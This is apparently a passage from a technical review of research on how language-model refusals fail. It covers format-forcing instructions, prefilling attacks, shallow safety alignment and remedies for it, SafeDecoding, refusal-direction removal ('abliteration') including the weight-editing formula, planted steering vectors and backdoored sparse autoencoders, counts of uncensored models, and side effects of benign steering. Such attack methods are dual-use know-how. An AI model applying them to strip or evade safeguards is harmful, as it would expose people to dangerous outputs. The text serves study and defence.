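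These rates do not measure the effect of the grammar alone, because the divided version also depends on concealment, and an attacker can split up a request in an ordinary prompt too. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's safety training cannot stop such attacks once an attacker has access to the grammar. This is true of the forced text but less clearly true of the free text that follows, where a model that had learned to refuse after a bad start could still do so. Filtering the finished answer is also easier than filtering the inputs, because the harmful content must be readable in the answer to be useful.

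### When an instruction is enough

Models can also stop refusing when a user merely asks for a fixed format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studies this inside two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One version of the prompt listed four options and told the model to reply with a single letter, while the other omitted the options and let the model answer freely. No grammar constrained the output, so the models could have refused in both versions.

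The models almost never refused when the prompt demanded a letter, even on questions that Llama refused more than half the time when it could answer freely. They also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused. The instruction to give only a letter prevented the refusals, not the list of options. On questions that Llama mostly refused but could answer correctly, adding this instruction lowered the probability of a refusal's typical first token from about 0.5 to 0.05. The instruction worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message.

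Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, to see where the two kinds of answer diverge. In free answers, Llama's refusal token became gradually more likely from about layer 11 onwards. Under the letter instruction, the correct letter's probability rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal token stayed near zero. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction also fell, from 0.11 to 0.12 in the free version to about 0.035 in the letter version, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

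The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but switching off the heads restored only about a tenth of the refusal probability that Llama had without the letter instruction. In Qwen, refusal did not return. The practical harm is also smaller than in a jailbreak, since a letter only selects one of the answers the user supplied. The result matters mainly for testing, because a multiple-choice score measures what a model knows and is little evidence of whether it would refuse to explain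 it.

### Why the first words matter

An attacker who controls how a reply begins often doesn't need a grammar. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this works because of shallow safety alignment, their term for safety training that changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a reply. Zhao and colleagues also found this pattern.

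Refusals begin in very uniform ways. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then made base models start their replies with such phrases. Llama 2's base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a forced opening, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people rarely help after such a phrase. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin with one.

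Write the probability of a harmful answer $h$ as

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Training can make this product zero by making only the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. Anyone who supplies $h_1$ then gets the rest. Ordinary training gives the model little reason to lower the second factor. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn a penalty.

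Qi and colleagues measured the second factor by supplying the first tokens of harmful answers that another model had written. Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases with five such tokens and in 57.0% with 40. Shallow training also helps to explain why GCG needs to optimise only a compliant opening, and why repeated sampling works, since one first token that doesn't begin a refusal can be enough. It also makes refusals easy to remove by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and changed its predictions most at the start of the reply.

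### Training a model to recover

The remedy uses the attack as training data. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples that each consist of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and mixed in harmless requests $x'$ with the model's original answers $y'$ to preserve its usefulness:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

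The experiment used $\alpha=0.2$. Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When $k$ is above zero, the text switches from instructions to a refusal in the middle of a thought, which no person would write. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
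| Forced opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model did slightly worse on one general test, where judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That test does not measure false refusals.

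Recovery training worked most consistently against forced openings, which is expected because all the tested openings were within the range of lengths used in training. GCG attacks still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. Some of the gain against GCG and varied sampling may come from the ordinary refusals added to the training data rather than from teaching the model to recover. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training.

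For that last problem, Qi and colleagues proposed a training objective that penalises changes to the first five tokens of a reply much more than changes to later ones. With it, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2's attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. On three ordinary tasks, models fine-tuned this way mostly did as well as those fine-tuned with the standard objective, though Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this objective on its customers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

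Later methods look for safety signals deeper in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the activations there. As the answer gets longer, these activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly, so a model can represent an answer as harmful while still writing it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety training near the start of the reply but replaces the refusal phrase with a short written assessment and an explicit decision. The trained model differs from one without this training throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision. *ShallowDefend* still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, who measured models released in 2023 and 2024.

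### Favouring refusals during decoding

If the first tokens have so much influence on the rest of the response, a defender can also steer only those tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls shallow alignment a double-edged sword for this reason. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that even when a jailbreak works, the opening words of a refusal are usually still among the model's most probable next tokens. A modest increase in their probability can therefore make them rank first again.

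The push comes from SafeDecoding's expert, a second copy of the model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the original model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each step, the program takes the top-ranked tokens of both models and lengthens the two lists until they share at least five tokens. It then scores each shared token by

$$P(x)=p(x)+\alpha\big(p'(x)-p(x)\big),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha=3$. Suppose the original model gives a compliant opening 0.7 and a refusal 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.8, so the refusal wins, even though both models preferred to comply. The program applies this rule only to the first two tokens and then lets the original model continue alone. That keeps the added time to 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna.

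On Vicuna, which had little safety training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded on 40 to 100% of requests without a defence and on 0 to 9% with SafeDecoding. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. On Llama 2 with SafeDecoding, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time, and the helpfulness score fell from 6.38 to 6.07. Wei and colleagues' defence, which uses example refusals, stopped all six attacks on Llama 2 but lowered the helpfulness score to 3.96, a much larger drop than they had found on their own benchmarks.

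The success rates were measured by matching refusal phrases, which is risky because the method itself makes those phrases more likely. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. Keyword matching would count these responses as safe. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and its average ratings for Vicuna under attack stayed between 1.08 and 1.44, so most of the improvement is probably real. But the reversals show that the opening of a response does not always determine whether the rest is harmful.

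A rule for the first two tokens is also unlikely to do much once an attacker has supplied a longer opening, unless the expert has learned to refuse in the middle of an answer. As with DExperts, a negative $\alpha$ would reverse the method's effect.

### Leaving room for a refusal

Providers that offer constrained decoding can let the model refuse outside the required format. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, explains that a refusal may not fit the customer's schema, so the service returns it in a separate field that software can detect. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that refusals take precedence over the schema and have their own stop reason. Anthropic's grammars also do not apply to the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes before the answer. In the earlier example, allowing refusals outside the format would preserve the 95% chance of refusal. It does not help when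 the model fails to recognise the request as harmful, which Zhang and colleagues' divided attack is designed to cause.

Prefilled answers have a similar history. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended them for fixing a format, skipping introductions and staying in character during role play, and described the feature as unique to Claude. Qi and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that attackers could exploit prefilling. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. By April 2026, according to Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API*, it no longer worked on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

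Anthropic's guide to structured outputs lists prefilling as incompatible with JSON output but gives no reason. Safety is a plausible reason for removing prefilling, but there may also be a commercial one, since structured outputs, which Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced in November 2025, do the main job of prefilling more reliably. Removing prefilling takes away the most direct way to force an opening, but a schema that fixes the text of an early field could still force one unless the provider checks schemas or lets the model refuse.

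Anthropic has restricted other forms of control in its newer models. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers cannot turn off the model's thinking and can no longer force it to call a tool, so it can always reply in ordinary text. Separate safety classifiers, which a grammar cannot influence, can also decline a request. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the grammar and can write the start of every answer, so the only protection is safety training that holds beyond the first few tokens.

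## Steering vectors and the deliberate removal of refusal

Grammars and forced openings determine which words a model may write. Anyone who has a model's weights can also change the activations that produce those words by adding a direction to the residual stream or removing one from it. Researchers first used this to change a model's tone or make it flatter users less. The same operations can remove most of a model's refusals for a few dollars, and people have published thousands of models altered in this or similar ways.

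### How to make and apply a steering vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) makes a vector from two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate". A program runs the model on each prompt, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one from the other. A single pair also captures accidental differences between the two prompts, and averaging over many pairs reduces these. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore uses many pairs $(x_i^+,x_i^-)$ of texts that do and do not show the behaviour:

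$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^+)-h(x_i^-)\big),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation that text $x$ produces at the chosen layer. During generation, the program replaces each activation $h$ with $h'$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

The texts don't have to come in pairs. Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions instead of thousands, and averaged $(4,5)$ over harmful requests and $(1,1)$ over harmless ones. The difference is $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. A new harmful request produces the activation $x=(5,5)$, whose component along $\hat r$ is $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$. The program can now do three things with the direction.

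| Operation | Resulting activation | Component along $\hat r$ | Component at right angles to $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| Add $r$ | (8, 9) | 12 | 1 |
| Subtract $r$ | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Project out: $x-\hat r\hat r^{\top}x$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

Subtraction moves every activation by the same distance, while projection removes only the activation's component along the refusal direction $\hat r$. A typical harmless activation, $(1,1)$, has a component of 1.4. Projection moves it by 1.4, but subtraction moves it by 5, to a component of −3.6, well outside the normal range. Projection also gives the same result for $\hat r$ and $-\hat r$. If a developer publishes a vector for strengthening refusals, someone else can therefore use it to remove them without reversing its sign.

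### What steering vectors are for

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was an early target of steering. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* gives the example of a user who plans to eat only desserts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model praised the plan when the sycophancy vector was added and recommended a balanced diet when the vector was subtracted. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) explicitly aims to control sycophancy in both directions.

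*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment, refusal and instruction following among the other properties that researchers have steered. Some newer vectors come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature often matches a recognisable concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* uses such features to make Llama 3.1 8B ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as its causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. The best score for how well the questions matched the intended kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.9 for four of the seven kinds.

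### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this at every layer and for each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, producing a candidate vector each time. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best prevented refusals when projected out of the activations and best caused them when added, while changing the model little in other respects.

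Adding the chosen vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Projecting out the vector's direction at every layer stopped most refusals of 100 harmful requests, and a safety classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. An earlier vector, made from multiple-choice answers, had changed refusals in multiple-choice tests but not in longer replies.

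Steering normally lasts only as long as the program applies it, but Arditi and colleagues showed that a projection can be made permanent. They replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W'=W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W.$$

The altered model can no longer produce activations with a component along $\hat r$, so it behaves exactly like the steered model and needs no special software to run. The procedure cost less than $5 in computation for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike fine-tuning a model to comply, it requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers, only harmful instructions.

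Arditi and colleagues tested the altered models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, and the table gives the attack success rates. GCG optimised a separate adversarial suffix for each request, whereas removing the direction is a single change that applies to all of them.

| Model | No attack | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
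|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | – |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's does not, although further tests suggested that the wording explains only part of the difference. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the attack success rates without it are the relevant ones for a downloaded model. Llama 2's low rates with the prompt hint that it can also refuse in a way that doesn't depend on this one direction. Each request got a single reply, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, so repeated sampling did not inflate any of these rates.

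The refusal direction may also explain how some prompt attacks work. In the smallest Qwen model, harmful requests produced a strong component along the direction, even with a random suffix. With an adversarial suffix, the component fell to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix their attention shifted to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model, so other suffixes may work differently.

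### What removal costs the model

Removing the direction barely affected the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

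Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to lose more capability when refusal is removed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed a refusal direction from four such models, and their scores on difficult mathematics, science and general reasoning tests generally fell. That direction, taken from activations during the written reasoning, had little in common with the direction at the end of the prompt, so several directions probably contribute to refusal in these models.

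It's also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect on the model's behaviour, and acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later research that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal.

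### Refusal in several dimensions

The difference between averages may not be the best direction, or the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions by gradient descent. They trained each direction so that projecting it out would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. These directions ended refusals about as well as the difference between averages did, and the models lost about 40% less accuracy on TruthfulQA.

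They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone consists of every combination

$$\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

of $N$ directions at right angles to each other, excluding zero. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger models supported more dimensions. The quality was uneven, because as they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cone worked poorly.

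Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing one in an early layer can weaken the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test and still controlled refusal, though each additional one did so less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four independent directions together prevented more refusals than removing the usual single one. Prompts can also suppress these directions, and adversarial suffixes optimised to suppress one of them succeeded on 36% of requests.

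An attacker can remove refusal by removing any one of a cone's better directions. Refusal would be harder to remove if it were redundant, surviving until several directions were gone. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy in Qwen3, a family of reasoning models. Removing one direction was enough in the smaller models, but the 8-billion-parameter model answered more than half of harmful requests only after at least three were removed. The method of finding the directions made no difference. Such redundancy is only a small obstacle, because removing three directions takes little more work than removing one.

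In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. They did this in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

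Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the models refused more of both, and at the highest strengths most directions made them refuse nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions for harmful content produced moral judgments or warnings about the law. Analysis with an SAE gave a possible explanation, which is that the directions share a core of features and differ in a longer list of specialised ones.

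Adding a refusal direction therefore makes a model safer but also increases false refusals. A better choice of direction may improve this tradeoff. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, at any given rate of false refusals on XSTest, a model refused more harmful requests when steered with their optimised directions than with the difference between averages. Joad and colleagues compared only differences between averages, so the two results are compatible.

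Removing refusal depended much more on the choice of direction. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that each model normally refused and counted how many it no longer refused after the intervention.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

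Geometry explains part of the mixture's advantage. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, projecting out one leaves $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx87\%$ of the other's length. Projecting out the average of 11 such directions leaves about 67% of each one's length. The measured advantage is larger than this difference, probably because later layers build on components that earlier layers no longer produce.

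An attacker can therefore overcome different kinds of refusal by using more varied prompts. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four collections, which may be why their single direction worked so widely. Joad and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently.

There is some evidence that newer models resist removal better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four recent open-weight models with their predecessors, averaging results across three methods of abliteration, the popular name for removing refusal directions. The share of requests that the altered model still refused was 36.9 percentage points higher in the newer Olmo model than in its predecessor, 10.7 points higher in Qwen, 4.7 points higher in Gemma and 1.2 points lower in Mistral Small. Because results varied between repeated runs, each figure is uncertain by about 15 points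 either way, and only the Olmo result is clearly an increase.

Developers can also design models to resist the removal of refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests that varied refusal wording in the training data can spread refusal over more dimensions. *INSEP* (2026) trains a model so that its refusal direction is hard to estimate.

### Vectors planted by someone else

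In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, but steering also allows attacks in which the user is the victim. Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, consider an attacker who adds hidden steering vectors to an open-weight model and then offers it through a website or a model-sharing platform. The users' prompts look normal, and the weights are unchanged. The vectors come from the difference between the activations of an aligned model and an unaligned one, much as emulated disalignment uses the difference between such models' probabilities.

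With ordinary questions as prompts, steering reduced refusals of harmful requests from 75.6% to 48.3% on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 81.9% to 1.7% on Vicuna 7B. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell from 65.5% to 55.3% on Llama and from 29.4% to 25.2% on Vicuna. Wang and Shu note that some of the harmful answers would have been of little practical use, so the fall in refusals overstates the harm. Lower truthfulness may matter more to an unsuspecting user, because no refusal would alert them to the problem.

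An attacker can also hide the change in an interpretability tool. Ahlers and colleagues altered sparse autoencoders (SAEs) so that when someone used one with an unmodified language model, the model wrote an extra, harmless line of code that prints a greeting. Across all the layers they tested, the median success rate was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. At some layers of Gemma, they could make the behaviour depend almost perfectly on which year the prompt mentioned.

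The attack alters only how the SAE turns features back into activations, so looking at which features are active would not reveal the change. Several standard measures of SAE quality also barely changed, although one fell by 16.3 percentage points in one Qwen layer. Anyone who installs an SAE from an outside source therefore has to test what the model writes with the SAE in place, and even that can miss a behaviour that depends on a particular cue.

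### How widely people share models without refusals

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of models whose makers deliberately removed safety behaviour. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it reports 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on home computers. Some makers removed a refusal direction, while others fine-tuned the model on compliant answers. A language model classified the repositories without human checks, so the totals are approximate.

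Until November 2025, removing a refusal direction required some knowledge of how transformers work. A free program then reduced the process to a single command. Makers published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. In early 2026, makers used the program for 54% of new originals.

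Arditi and colleagues judged in 2024 that their method only marginally lowered the barrier to jailbreaking open-weight models, because fine-tuning could already do it. That was reasonable with respect to people who could fine-tune a model. The later figures show that many more people produced jailbroken models once the method required almost no skill, although the release of new base models may also have contributed.

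The increase in models did not immediately lead to more use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend models without refusals. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before the new program appeared, and coincided with improvements in software that makes models easy to download and run. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

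Other counts differ because they define and search for such models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few very popular models can greatly raise such an average. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 models listed as "abliterated" in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A model with that label may still refuse some requests.

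*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) catalogued 8,608 repositories and tested 20 of the altered models. According to 10a Labs' summary of the study, the altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The labels therefore usually correspond to a real, though incomplete, change in behavior.

Taking these models down does little once copies exist. The three most active accounts that repackage models had produced 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of its models remain elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the models it identified carried the platform's not-for-all-audiences warning. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the platform had removed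 one model marketed for cyberattacks. More than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" had been available there in July, and many remained.

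## Safety side effects of harmless steering

The makers of those altered models removed refusals on purpose, but a developer can also weaken refusals by accident while steering a model to be more helpful or to format its answers more neatly. The developer may never notice if the tests contain no harmful requests. Studies published since 2025 consistently report this effect but give different explanations for it, and which one is right affects whether a developer can prevent it.

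### Random directions and everyday concepts

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) first steered models with 1,000 random vectors, which have no meaning. They added each vector at the middle layer of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The unsteered models answered none of these requests. For a random vector and a random request, the chance of a harmful answer was 4.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. On Llama, the rate was 13% for requests about fraud and 0.1% for sexual content.

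The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, while the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference gives 1% to 13%. The main experiments in the revised version add a vector half to three quarters as long as the model's average activation. At these moderate strengths, Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Stronger steering can do more harm, and on one request Llama's rate of harmful compliance reached 18% with a vector twice as long as the average activation. Milder settings are therefore the most likely reason for the lower range. That range is also more relevant to harmless use, because a developer would avoid a strength that visibly damages the model.

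Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with 817 of them produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and steering with 353 produced harmful answers to at least five. (One caption in the revised paper gives 668 instead of 353, apparently left over from an earlier version.) Random directions were about as harmful, with 387 of 1,000 producing harmful answers to at least five requests. The most harmful feature, which produced harmful answers to 35 requests, represents verbs that express possibility, such as "might". Others represent lists of options and brand identity, so a reviewer who read only the labels would have no reason to reject them.

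A feature that broke a request in one category seldom broke a random request in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that testing features on a few harmful prompts cannot make them safe to use. Their counts suggest that such tests would still catch the worst features. If every feature had an independent 4.6% chance of breaking each request, only about 1% of features would break none of the 100. Instead, 18% broke none and one broke 35, so some features are much riskier than others. A test with 20 random requests would almost certainly expose a feature that breaks 35 in 100, but about two thirds of the time it would miss one that breaks 2 in 100.

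Attackers can also use random vectors deliberately. Korznikov and colleagues looked for 20 random vectors that each made a model answer the same harmful request, which typically took 100 to 500 tries, and averaged them. On Falcon3 7B, the averaged vector succeeded 63.4% of the time on the other 99 requests, compared with 5.7% for single random vectors. On Llama 3.1 70B it succeeded 50.4% of the time, about twice the random rate, but on Qwen2.5 32B it did worse than random vectors. An attacker only needs to be able to steer the model and read its answers, and some companies sell this access. Through a public interface from Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, steering with the "brand identity" feature at default settings made Llama 3.1 8B comply with several harmful requests, often after a disclaimer.

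### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a developer adds one fixed vector to make a model more useful, and an attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, and a JSON vector from 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON output.

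Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% on Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2% to 0% on Llama 3 8B and from 18% to 1% on Gemma 7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Both vectors also made the models less safe. When the researchers sent 400 harmful requests from HarmBench without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. They then ran three automated attacks, which repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the model's answers. The table shows their success rates on Llama 2.

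| Attack | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoP, 400 requests | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR, 50 requests | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP, 50 requests | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The smaller differences are uncertain, because with 50 requests a rise from 10% to 14% is only two more successes. The compliance result is unsurprising, because that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. For Llama 3, the added risk brought little benefit, because the model already refused only 2% of harmless requests. The JSON result is more informative, because nobody designed that vector to affect refusals. It fits Epifantsev and colleagues' finding that merely asking for a fixed format can suppress a refusal.

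Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to shallow safety alignment, because both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply. They also projected the activations of harmful requests onto two dimensions, where steering moved about 60% of them across a line separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The projection distorts distances, so the percentage is only illustrative. In a preliminary test, a compliance vector built from both harmless and harmful requests did less damage.

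Steering can make a model less safe even when the method is designed to prevent this. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III tested five ways to reduce false refusals in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every method included a measure to preserve refusals of harmful requests. This mostly worked on plain harmful requests, where the share of safe responses changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points. When they put a jailbreak prompt before the same requests, the share fell in every case, by 5 to 30 points. A developer who tested only plain requests would have judged most of these interventions safe.

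### Similarity to the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a property that predicts which vectors do harm. They tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They combined steering with two simple jailbreak templates. One, prefix injection, makes the model begin with a given sentence. The other, refusal suppression, forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

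Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a template, the change was usually below 15 points. Sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful, for no obvious reason. Some protective vectors also had drawbacks, such as one for opposing LGBTQ rights that sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models.

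The vectors' geometry was a better guide than their meaning. For each vector $v$, Li and colleagues measured how much attack success changed per unit of steering strength. They then fitted a straight line to these slopes, using the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction $\hat r$:

$$\text{slope}(v)=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\cos(v,\hat r)+\varepsilon.$$

A negative $\gamma_1$ means that vectors pointing away from refusal make attacks more successful. The table gives the results for prefix injection.

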